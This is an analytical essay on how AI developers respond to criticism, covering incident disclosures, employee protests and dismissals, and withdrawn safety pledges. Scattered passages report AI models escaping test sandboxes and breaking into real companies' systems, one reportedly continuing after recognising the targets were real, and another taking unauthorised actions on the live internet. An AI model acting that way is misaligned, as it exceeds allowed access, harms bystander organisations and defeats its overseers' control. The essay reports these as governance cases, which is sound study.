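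Google argued that it had nothing to disclose. It said that Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it realised that the target was real, and it compared the episode to researchers finding security flaws and reporting them to the owner. It did not regard the behaviour as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, so it wasn't hiding the matter from those most directly affected. It could also point to a difference from Anthropic's case, in which Claude carried on after recognising that it had reached real companies' systems, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*.

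However, Gemini had already gained access by the time it stopped, and the account of how it behaved afterwards comes from Google. If a company discloses only harmful incidents, it also decides what counts as harm. Anthropic and Meta had let the public judge for itself, while Google did so only when a newspaper was about to report the incident. The delay seems to have had little effect on investors, as Alphabet's shares were up 0.25% in after-hours trading when Asianet Newsable reported the story.

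The companies' attempts to blame the testing firm, Irregular, are fairly well supported, since the firm admits the mistake. Irregular said that human error had given a fictional company in its tests a name that matched a real internet domain, and that some test environments had internet access by accident (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes Google's case to its testing partner. Irregular was also involved in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

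Sharing a testing firm may have made the companies more open. Once one client had published, the others had to expect questions about whether the same thing had happened to them. Anthropic's announcement is therefore better evidence of willingness to disclose than Meta's, which came when the story was already out. None of these reports mentions a case at xAI. There may have been none, or nobody may have found out about it.

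### Replies to Amodei's proposal

These break-ins were among the reasons Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists his three requests: embedded evaluators, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress. The criticism came from a competitor, which is unusual, and it applied to his own company as much as to the others.

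Altman replied on X that committing to such evaluators was "a great idea, and we will do the same". He also suggested that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing to concentrate on safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right". Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment. IBTimes Australia concludes that all four companies accepted the evaluators as a constraint, but this reads too much into Musk's post, which doesn't mention evaluators.

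Zuckerberg disagreed in a post on 15 September. He argued that AI companies already have reasons to make their models safe, because customers won't use an agent that ignores their instructions and companies are liable for harm their systems do. He concluded that each company can slow down by itself when safety requires it. He said that Meta had done so, delaying its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. Mathur (2026) also reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that he wanted more independent evaluators and called them established practice in several areas at Meta. He proposed that companies put most of their computing power into products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI.

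His argument about incentives works best for harms that customers notice. The organisations whose systems the models entered that summer were mostly bystanders, not customers, and a developer's users might never have heard of them. Liability would help in such cases only if the victim found out what happened and could prove it.

Still, Zuckerberg's reply doesn't seem indifferent. He answered within three days, agreed with part of the proposal and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. If his account of the Muse delay is accurate, Meta had already made a sacrifice for safety, which neither Musk nor Hassabis claimed to have done in their replies. He said the delay was ordinary work that Meta would have done anyway, so by his account it wasn't a concession to critics. Amodei has said much the same about Anthropic's safety measures, and it would be inconsistent to accept the claim from one and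 treat it as evasion from the other. Zuckerberg's support for evaluators is vaguer, since he didn't offer them the same access as employees.

Some critics called the informal agreement among the other companies a cartel, because competitors who agree to slow down together are also agreeing to compete less. That would be a respectable reason for Zuckerberg to refuse, although he didn't give it in the parts of the post that were reported.

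The endorsements had no visible effect on product releases. By 8 October, Anthropic had released two more models, OpenAI had begun rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google had announced a workplace agent. This is weak evidence of bad faith, because one of Anthropic's models was a cheap one and a new interface doesn't advance the frontier. The companies' dealings with evaluators are a better test. Anthropic had METR's researchers in place within five weeks, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November.

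### Where the usual contrast fails

The table places each company on the six-step scale described at the start: silence (1), attack (2), reassuring words (3), disclosure (4), written policy change (5) and a costly change in conduct (6). The placings involve some judgement.

| Company | 2026 index survey | Break-ins during tests | First reply to Amodei | Furthest step so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
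| Anthropic | 4 | 4, after searching its own records | Made the proposal | 6, embedded evaluators free to publish |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4, after the victim went public | 3, with a specific promise | 6, though less than Altman promised |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 1, then 4 when a newspaper asked | 3 | 5, a broader safety framework |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 3, rejecting a joint slowdown | 5, a fuller safety framework; 6 if the Muse delay counts |
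| xAI | 1 | No known case | 3 | 5, a framework that doesn't bind its release decisions |

The last column shows the usual contrast between developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have made a costly change that critics had asked for and outsiders can check, and they also have the highest scores in the latest index. Most of xAI's record in 2026 also fits its reputation.

The other columns don't fit the split between responsive and unresponsive companies well. Meta answered the same survey as OpenAI and disclosed its break-in about a month before Google did. Google DeepMind has endorsed more of what critics say than Meta has, but its parent company, unlike Meta, waited for a reporter before disclosing. xAI took part in the index three times before it stopped, while OpenAI refused at first. So two of the better habits of the supposedly responsive companies are quite recent, as is one of xAI's worst.

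There is also little reason now to treat Meta and xAI as one case. They were level in December 2025 but far apart by the following summer. A single founder controlled each company throughout, so founder control alone does not explain why one improved while the other got worse.

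## Do employees force companies to answer?

Employees usually learn of a safety problem before customers, investors or regulators do, and a developer can't quickly replace the few people who understand its models. Employees should therefore have a better chance than most other groups of getting an answer. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can either leave (exit) or complain (voice).

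When an employee exits, the developer loses their work and may put off potential recruits. Turning down a job offer has much the same effect. Voice causes the developer no direct loss, but managers have more reason to listen to someone who could quickly find another job. Hirschman also noticed that exit can undermine voice, because the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, which leaves the complaining to people who care less. Loyalty delays this, since people who feel attached to an organisation will argue with it for longer before they leave.

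Not every developer has many employees who would act on safety concerns. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that since its founding, OpenAI has had researchers working on the danger of losing control of advanced AI. These researchers work in the same small field as many of the company's outside critics, so criticism reaches them easily. A developer whose engineers think the danger is exaggerated can ignore the same criticism without losing anyone it wants to keep.

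Staff don't always push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and most of the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. The threat worked. Altman was back within days, and three directors whom Goldman describes as focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) lost their seats.

### The exit agreements of May 2024

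The clearest success for employees concerned the exit agreement that OpenAI asked them to sign when they left, which Kelsey Piper described in Vox on 17 May 2024. It barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many of them, it was probably worth millions of dollars. People who join start-ups accept lower starting salaries in the hope that such stakes will pay off, according to Business Insider, so OpenAI was in effect threatening to take back their wages.

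An agreement that forbids signers from revealing it exists stays secret only if everyone signs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and said publicly that this meant giving up his equity. After her first report, Piper obtained hundreds of pages of leaked company documents. According to Vox, one letter gave a departing employee 60 days to sign, and in two other cases the papers expired after seven days.

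OpenAI backed down over former employees' equity in less than a week. On Saturday 18 May, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He apologised for the terms and said that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, as Gizmodo reported. On Wednesday 22 May, Vox published the leaked documents. They included incorporation papers from April 2023, which Altman had signed, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also released most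 of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

Almost everything favoured a concession in this case. OpenAI lost very little by giving up a threat that it said it had never carried out. The threat affected every employee, including those with no opinion about AI safety, and a recruit comparing job offers would have had to wonder what a stake in OpenAI was worth. Altman's apology might have been enough if the documents had not come out four days later and cast doubt on it. But the employees were defending their own pay, so their victory is weak evidence that they could win an argument about safety.

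The reversal also had limits. That summer, a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would give up its other means of penalising critics, such as excluding them from the private sales in which staff can sell their equity (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied only that it would not cancel anyone's equity.

Anthropic made a smaller admission in July 2024. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, that this conflicted with its mission, and that it had begun removing them in June. He added that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. By his account, the company started within weeks of OpenAI's embarrassment, so it seems to have acted before critics turned to it. Meta, by contrast, has enforced such an agreement against a former employee over her book.

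### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), all the signatories were from OpenAI except two, one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. About half signed anonymously. Nobody from Meta or xAI signed.

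The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. BGR's *Whistleblowers Might Be The Best Way To Keep Us Safe From AI* quotes this passage. They asked developers to make four promises:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money already earned;
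2. to give staff an anonymous way of taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff can raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI had already granted most of the first demand twelve days earlier. The fourth is much harder to grant, because the company would have to let employees judge when to reveal its confidential information, while its rivals kept theirs secret. Progress on the second was slow enough that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, raised it in Senate testimony that September, asking for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection when they speak (Saunders, 2024).

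Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret the whistleblowers' letter according to their existing views of the AI safety movement. People worried about catastrophe would take it as confirmation, and others would see another warning without compelling evidence. The evidence most likely to persuade a sceptic was confidential, and the signatories were asking for the right to disclose it.

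### The reply to Jan Leike

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left the company the same week Vox published its first report. They had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that the team had been short of computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied on 18 May, the day Altman gave way over equity. They promised to keep raising the standard of safety work and accepted that this might delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* also cites the safety framework OpenAI had adopted the year before. Neither promised the computing power that Leike said he had lacked. OpenAI disbanded the team and said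 it was spreading the work across the company.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. The senators asked in their letter whether it still meant to keep the pledge. OpenAI said that it did, and that the 20% had always been for safety work across the company. The original announcement did mention other teams, but it was about controlling superintelligence, not safety in general.

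The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised share would be 2% of the new total, spread over four years. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI delivered that share.

OpenAI set up a safety and security committee that month, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. But Kokotajlo told Goldman that, by his estimate, about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by then. This is the only published count, and it comes from a critic who had already left the company. He also said that some members of the disbanded team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but gave no figure of its own.

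Over one weekend, OpenAI promised to drop its threat over employees' equity but responded to a complaint about safety resources with reassurance. A company can't use the same computing power for both safety and products, and a shortage for safety work worries far fewer employees than a threat to their savings.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff at several developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a coordinated slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, one of three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, coined the word "pacing", according to the three researchers' letter to the company. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes her as putting the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessing that this was 8–10% of all staff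 at the leading laboratories. Her figures don't show which companies the signatories worked for.

Employees are safer when many speak up together, since no developer could dismiss a tenth of its staff. But the signatures alone drew little public response from company heads. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes what happened next. METR's August report on the attack alarmed Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. He resigned days later, warning publicly that some of the people building AI saw a real possibility that it would kill everyone. His warning went viral, and on 12 September both Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing.

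This order of events fits the research on boycotts, which attributes much of their effect to press coverage. Amodei may have needed little persuading, however, and backing the idea did not commit either company to slowing down alone. Staff had asked for government and industry-wide action, so an executive could agree with them and wait for governments and other companies to act.

OpenAI gave a more familiar reply when David Robinson resigned later that autumn. He had helped draft the company's safety framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. In *The Atlantic* he argued that OpenAI needed the kind of safeguards that nuclear power and aviation have. The company answered that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses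 training or holds models back when it has to. In a post before he left, quoted in Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, Robinson had written that things at OpenAI were "changing significantly by the day", which suggests he thought the company was responding to something, though he didn't know whether the change was fast enough.

Complaints that stay inside a company seem to achieve less. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports, citing five people, that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. One of the five said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face.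 The timing suggests that a public embarrassment achieved what years of private warnings had not. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over Wang, Korbak and Balesni began with a leak on 1 September, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people can see how a model reaches its decisions.

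OpenAI suspected that three employees had passed secrets about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The researcher was then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research and was helping METR with its investigation. OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

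OpenAI says the fired researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it tolerates good-faith mistakes. It has not said publicly what the breach was, although employers may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff.

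All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. The Redwood researcher also denies leaking to reporters. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, believes the company dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its models, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to talk to the Redwood researcher and shared with him only a version of a safety proposal that contained no company secrets.

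Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work and had not removed it when she asked nearly a year earlier, and she told the company immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI may have found real breaches and still have been readier to punish people who had been a nuisance to it. The best evidence would be how it treats other employees who do the same things. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and OpenAI's investigators questioned people besides these three. If some of them used Signal the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look stronger, though OpenAI could still point to the breach it has not described.

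Mowshowitz observed that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, while current staff had said nothing. One reason outsiders are suspicious is that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. That is only his account, and companies do sometimes dismiss people for real leaks.

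Whether staff can put pressure on OpenAI depends less on its motive than on what the remaining employees believe about that motive. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. In their letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion with outside researchers and set clear rules on how staff may work with such groups. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports a staff memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

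Agreeing was easy, since the company had already promised the first and was unlikely to oppose the others publicly. The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). That did not happen. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR.

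### The Kim lawsuit against xAI

xAI has seen few public protests by its staff, but a former engineer, Devin Kim, says that he complained internally and lost his job for it. He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. His claims, which no court has tested, are that he repeatedly warned the company's leaders about weak safeguards on Grok, including the risk of its spreading information about weapons of mass destruction. He says that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership. According to Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, the suit mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and not Musk. The companies had not responded publicly when Mullick reported the case.

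If Kim is right, at least one xAI employee spoke up, and outsiders learned of it only nine months after he left. The press reported OpenAI's dismissals within days. A company with few safety staff will have few safety resignations, so the small amount of public protest at xAI is not evidence that its staff are content.

### Whether departures use up the pressure

Under the concession rule, exit can weaken later pressure on a company, as Hirschman worried. Suppose 20 researchers at a company care enough about safety to leave over it, and each departure costs the company $1 million. A dispute that would drive out half of them threatens a loss of $10 million. Settling would cost $7 million, but the company underestimates how many would leave and refuses. Ten people quit. In a similar dispute later, losing half of the remaining ten would cost $5 million. The company now has good reason to refuse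 the same $7 million request, unless it has hired new people who care as much.

OpenAI apparently did hire people deeply worried about AI risk. Korbak and Balesni both joined after their 2025 paper, and so after the departures that Kokotajlo counted, although the previous year's scandals should have put such people off more than anyone. Perhaps they hoped to change the company from inside. Two cases don't show how recruits in general decide, but they do suggest that criticism deters fewer recruits than a developer's critics might hope.

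Departures also become less newsworthy as they become more common. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that resigning from OpenAI in protest had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. Many people leave for ordinary reasons too. Mint lists ten other prominent departures from OpenAI in 2026, including the chief operating officer, the chief marketing officer, and the heads of ethics and safety systems. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone left in protest unless that person explains why.

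Employees who explain why they left often become more effective critics. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He complained that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that people tend to dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype (Fortune, 2024). Others moved to places where their knowledge could still affect developers. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, which deprived OpenAI of a senior researcher and strengthened a competitor.

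Former employees can also appeal to people who have more power over a company than they had as staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that in 2025 a group of former employees joined outside experts in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. Talks with those officials were among the reasons OpenAI gave soon afterwards for leaving its nonprofit in control. The former employees no longer had work to withhold from OpenAI, but the attorneys general could have taken it to court.

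## Does a public safety mission make a company easier to move?

Critics can quote a company's promises against it, and Anthropic has made many. According to its statement of core views, its founders started the company because they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and weren't confident that it would go well. If a public mission makes a developer more responsive to criticism, the effect should be clearest at Anthropic. But in 2026 the company gave outside evaluators unusually wide access and also withdrew its best-known safety pledge.

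### The cost of hypocrisy

Suppose two developers each release a model without a system card. One has never promised much about safety, so a potential recruit learns little from the omission. The other has presented itself for years as the careful one, and it loses more from the same lapse because the recruit now has a reason to doubt everything else it says about itself.

A company with a public safety mission probably also has more to lose through its staff, because some of them took the job for the mission and will mind more than most if the company betrays it. When Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements in 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish said one reason was that they conflicted with its mission. Customers who chose Claude because Anthropic seemed careful would also have a reason to leave, though it is hard to know how many there are.

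If Anthropic gives way to critics more often than its rivals do because its founders agree with the critics, its reputation may explain little of the difference.

A company accused of hypocrisy can either improve its conduct or weaken its promises. Suppose a company has pledged to pause development in some future emergency. Pausing would cost it $50 million, breaking the pledge would cost $10 million in lost recruits and customers, and openly withdrawing the pledge beforehand would cost $3 million. If the emergency comes, the company will break the pledge, because that is cheaper than pausing. The expected cost of leaving the pledge in place is therefore $10 million times the probability of the emergency, so the company does better to withdraw the pledge if that probability is above 30% and to leave it alone if it is below.

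If a stronger reputation for safety doubles the cost of breaking the pledge to $20 million, the company will withdraw the pledge sooner, once the probability of the emergency passes 15%, but it still won't pause. If the reputation also doubles the cost of withdrawing, the break-even point goes back to 30%. The pledge would produce a pause only if breaking it cost more than the $50 million that pausing costs, and withdrawing it beforehand cost more than the company expects to lose by keeping it. That expected loss is $10 million if the emergency has a 20% chance of happening.

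### A race to the top, or a shield

Anthropic says that its good practice also moves other companies, in what it calls a "race to the top". It argues that when one developer publishes a demanding safety policy, its rivals have a reason to match it, and governments may later turn the shared practice into law. Its main example is its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In a post about the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It adds that some companies copied its filters against bioweapons requests, and that the ideas helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

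Many companies did follow. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 others that have adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic may not deserve all the credit, because METR, a nonprofit, published its own case for such policies a week after Anthropic published its policy. Publishing a framework also takes fairly little work, so the filters, which have to be built and run, are better evidence for the argument.

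A race to the top can also reverse when one company weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge as permission to weaken their own. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs, although they may have had their own reasons.

Some critics think that a reputation for safety mostly protects the company that has it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made this complaint about security capabilities that Anthropic had announced but not released. She noted that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false alarm rate. In her view, its "safety first" image let it present withholding them as a public service, when the effect was to stop experts from checking its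 claims. Another commentator quoted alongside her thought the claims were substantial.

Both of them could be right, since a company can have a sound reason for withholding something and still benefit from nobody being able to test it. The shield is hard to measure because nobody sees how the public would have treated a less trusted company that did the same thing. Anthropic's score in the AI Safety Index is one small piece of evidence, since it barely moved after the company withdrew the pledge. Reviewers may have given Anthropic the benefit of the doubt, or they may have thought its new reports made up for the loss.

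### Anthropic's steps in 2026

| Date | What Anthropic did | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Withdrew the pause pledge and promised regular risk reports | Its models were nearing a threshold in the old policy |
| 2 April | Wrote into the policy that it remained free to pause | Readers had asked for clearer wording |
| April | Froze its training environments and moved engineers to security | Its own staff had found problems |
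| 29 April | Let its trust request outside reviews of risk reports | Critics had said that too few reports would get one |
| August | Paused some testing and training | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found three break-ins by its own models |
| 15 October | Gave METR access like an employee's | Amodei had promised it in September |

Several of these steps came shortly after criticism, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the criticism caused them, because people criticize Anthropic often.

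### The withdrawn pause pledge

The original policy set safeguards for each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

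On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not yet reached one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which contained neither that threshold nor the pause pledge.

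In the invented example, the company withdraws its pledge when it is likely to have to honour it, and Anthropic's timing looks much the same. Anthropic came close to admitting this when it argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic had other reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, so the thresholds were less clear than the company had expected. Governments had moved slowly. One company could not build some of the strongest safeguards alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest level of protection against model theft was "currently not possible". Competition also mattered. Semafor reports that an executive told *Time* that it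 made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic did not remove any safeguard already in place. It split its old commitments into a modest set it would keep whatever its rivals did and a more demanding set it recommended to the whole industry. It also promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, and some were easy to meet. One was to launch "moonshot" security research projects, and just over five weeks later Anthropic announced that it had done so and replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

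Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably after studying it. They thought it better for a company to be honest about what it would do than to maintain a promise it would probably break. Their main objection was that the change weakened the reputational pressure on Anthropic. If the company had released a model without adequate safeguards while the pledge stood, it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They didn't expect the same reaction to a risk report in which the company found the danger unacceptably high and justified the release anyway. Critics could no longer simply accuse the company of breaking its pledge, and would have to dispute a long document that it wrote itself.

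Anthropic answered some of the complaints in April. It credited readers with pointing out unclear wording and added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The company said this had always been true, so the addition created no new obligation. The change on 29 April was more substantial. Williams and Freund had complained in March that outside review would happen only under narrow conditions. Anthropic now allowed the trust that elects most of its board to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company didn't say that criticism prompted this, but the change matches the complaint and came about six weeks later.

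### The measures of 31 August

Anthropic's security announcement at the end of August described work that began months before the break-ins came to light, so that work was not a response to them. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the reassignment of 150 engineers to security as part of the company's answer to the break-ins. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the reassignment to an effort that began in early April, and says that most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for about a month from April. During the freeze, staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. These dates come from the company, but they also reflect poorly on it, since they mean that months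 of security work had failed to cover tests run by outside firms.

The steps that did follow the incidents were smaller but not trivial:

- Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until it had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.
- It paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August.
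- It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to cut off internet access by default, state in the prompt what the model may attack, and monitor the test as it runs.

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of its own accident prompted the search that uncovered the three break-ins. A rival's embarrassment seems to have influenced Anthropic more here than any critic did. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. By then Anthropic had to fix the problem regardless of its reputation. It could have done so quietly, though, and its mission may have influenced how much it disclosed. The post includes several unflattering details that outsiders were unlikely to discover, such as reviewers wrongly dismissing warnings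 about flawed environments.

### METR's access and its limits

Anthropic was already giving METR access before METR's October agreement, the summer's accidents and Amodei's essay. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of the February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

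Criticism may have changed the terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR called publicly for timely publication and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced that it would not veto METR's findings. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with the talks as saying that the company had recently become more open in them. Such an agreement takes more than a day to negotiate, but the press and METR were both pressing for publication rights during the talks, and Anthropic moved on that issue.

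METR's researchers still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The restriction on architecture could matter a good deal, because the dispute at OpenAI that autumn began with a report that a new technique had made the reasoning of one of its models harder to read. Reuters' sources say that to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as a trade secret. According to UA.News, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its evaluator.

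Redaction also affected an earlier project. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarises the finding as development being around twice as fast as a year earlier, and quotes McCandlish as saying that this work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them.

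Even so, the result was awkward for Anthropic, and a developer that refused METR access would have avoided it. In August the company had published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document said the true figure was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

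### Why critics won access but not the pledge

Giving six researchers access takes some office space and staff time and risks some embarrassment. A pause could cost far more. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.7 billion a month in the first nine months of 2026. A pause wouldn't have stopped that income at once, but customers could have moved to a competitor's newer model during the pause.

Critics also had no better company to point to, because no competitor was offering to pause alone. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that one company couldn't slow down without regulators. On evaluators, by contrast, Altman had already promised to match Anthropic, so any retreat would have looked bad beside a rival. The critics were also divided. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have honoured the pledge, and suggested more modest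 promises that it could keep, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals.

The mission also gave Anthropic an argument against pausing. It said that if it fell behind, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. McCandlish similarly defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. Meta could not easily use either argument, because it doesn't claim that the world is safer with Meta in the lead. Both arguments may be right, but they let a company refuse a safety demand on safety grounds, and outsiders can't test either without information the company holds.

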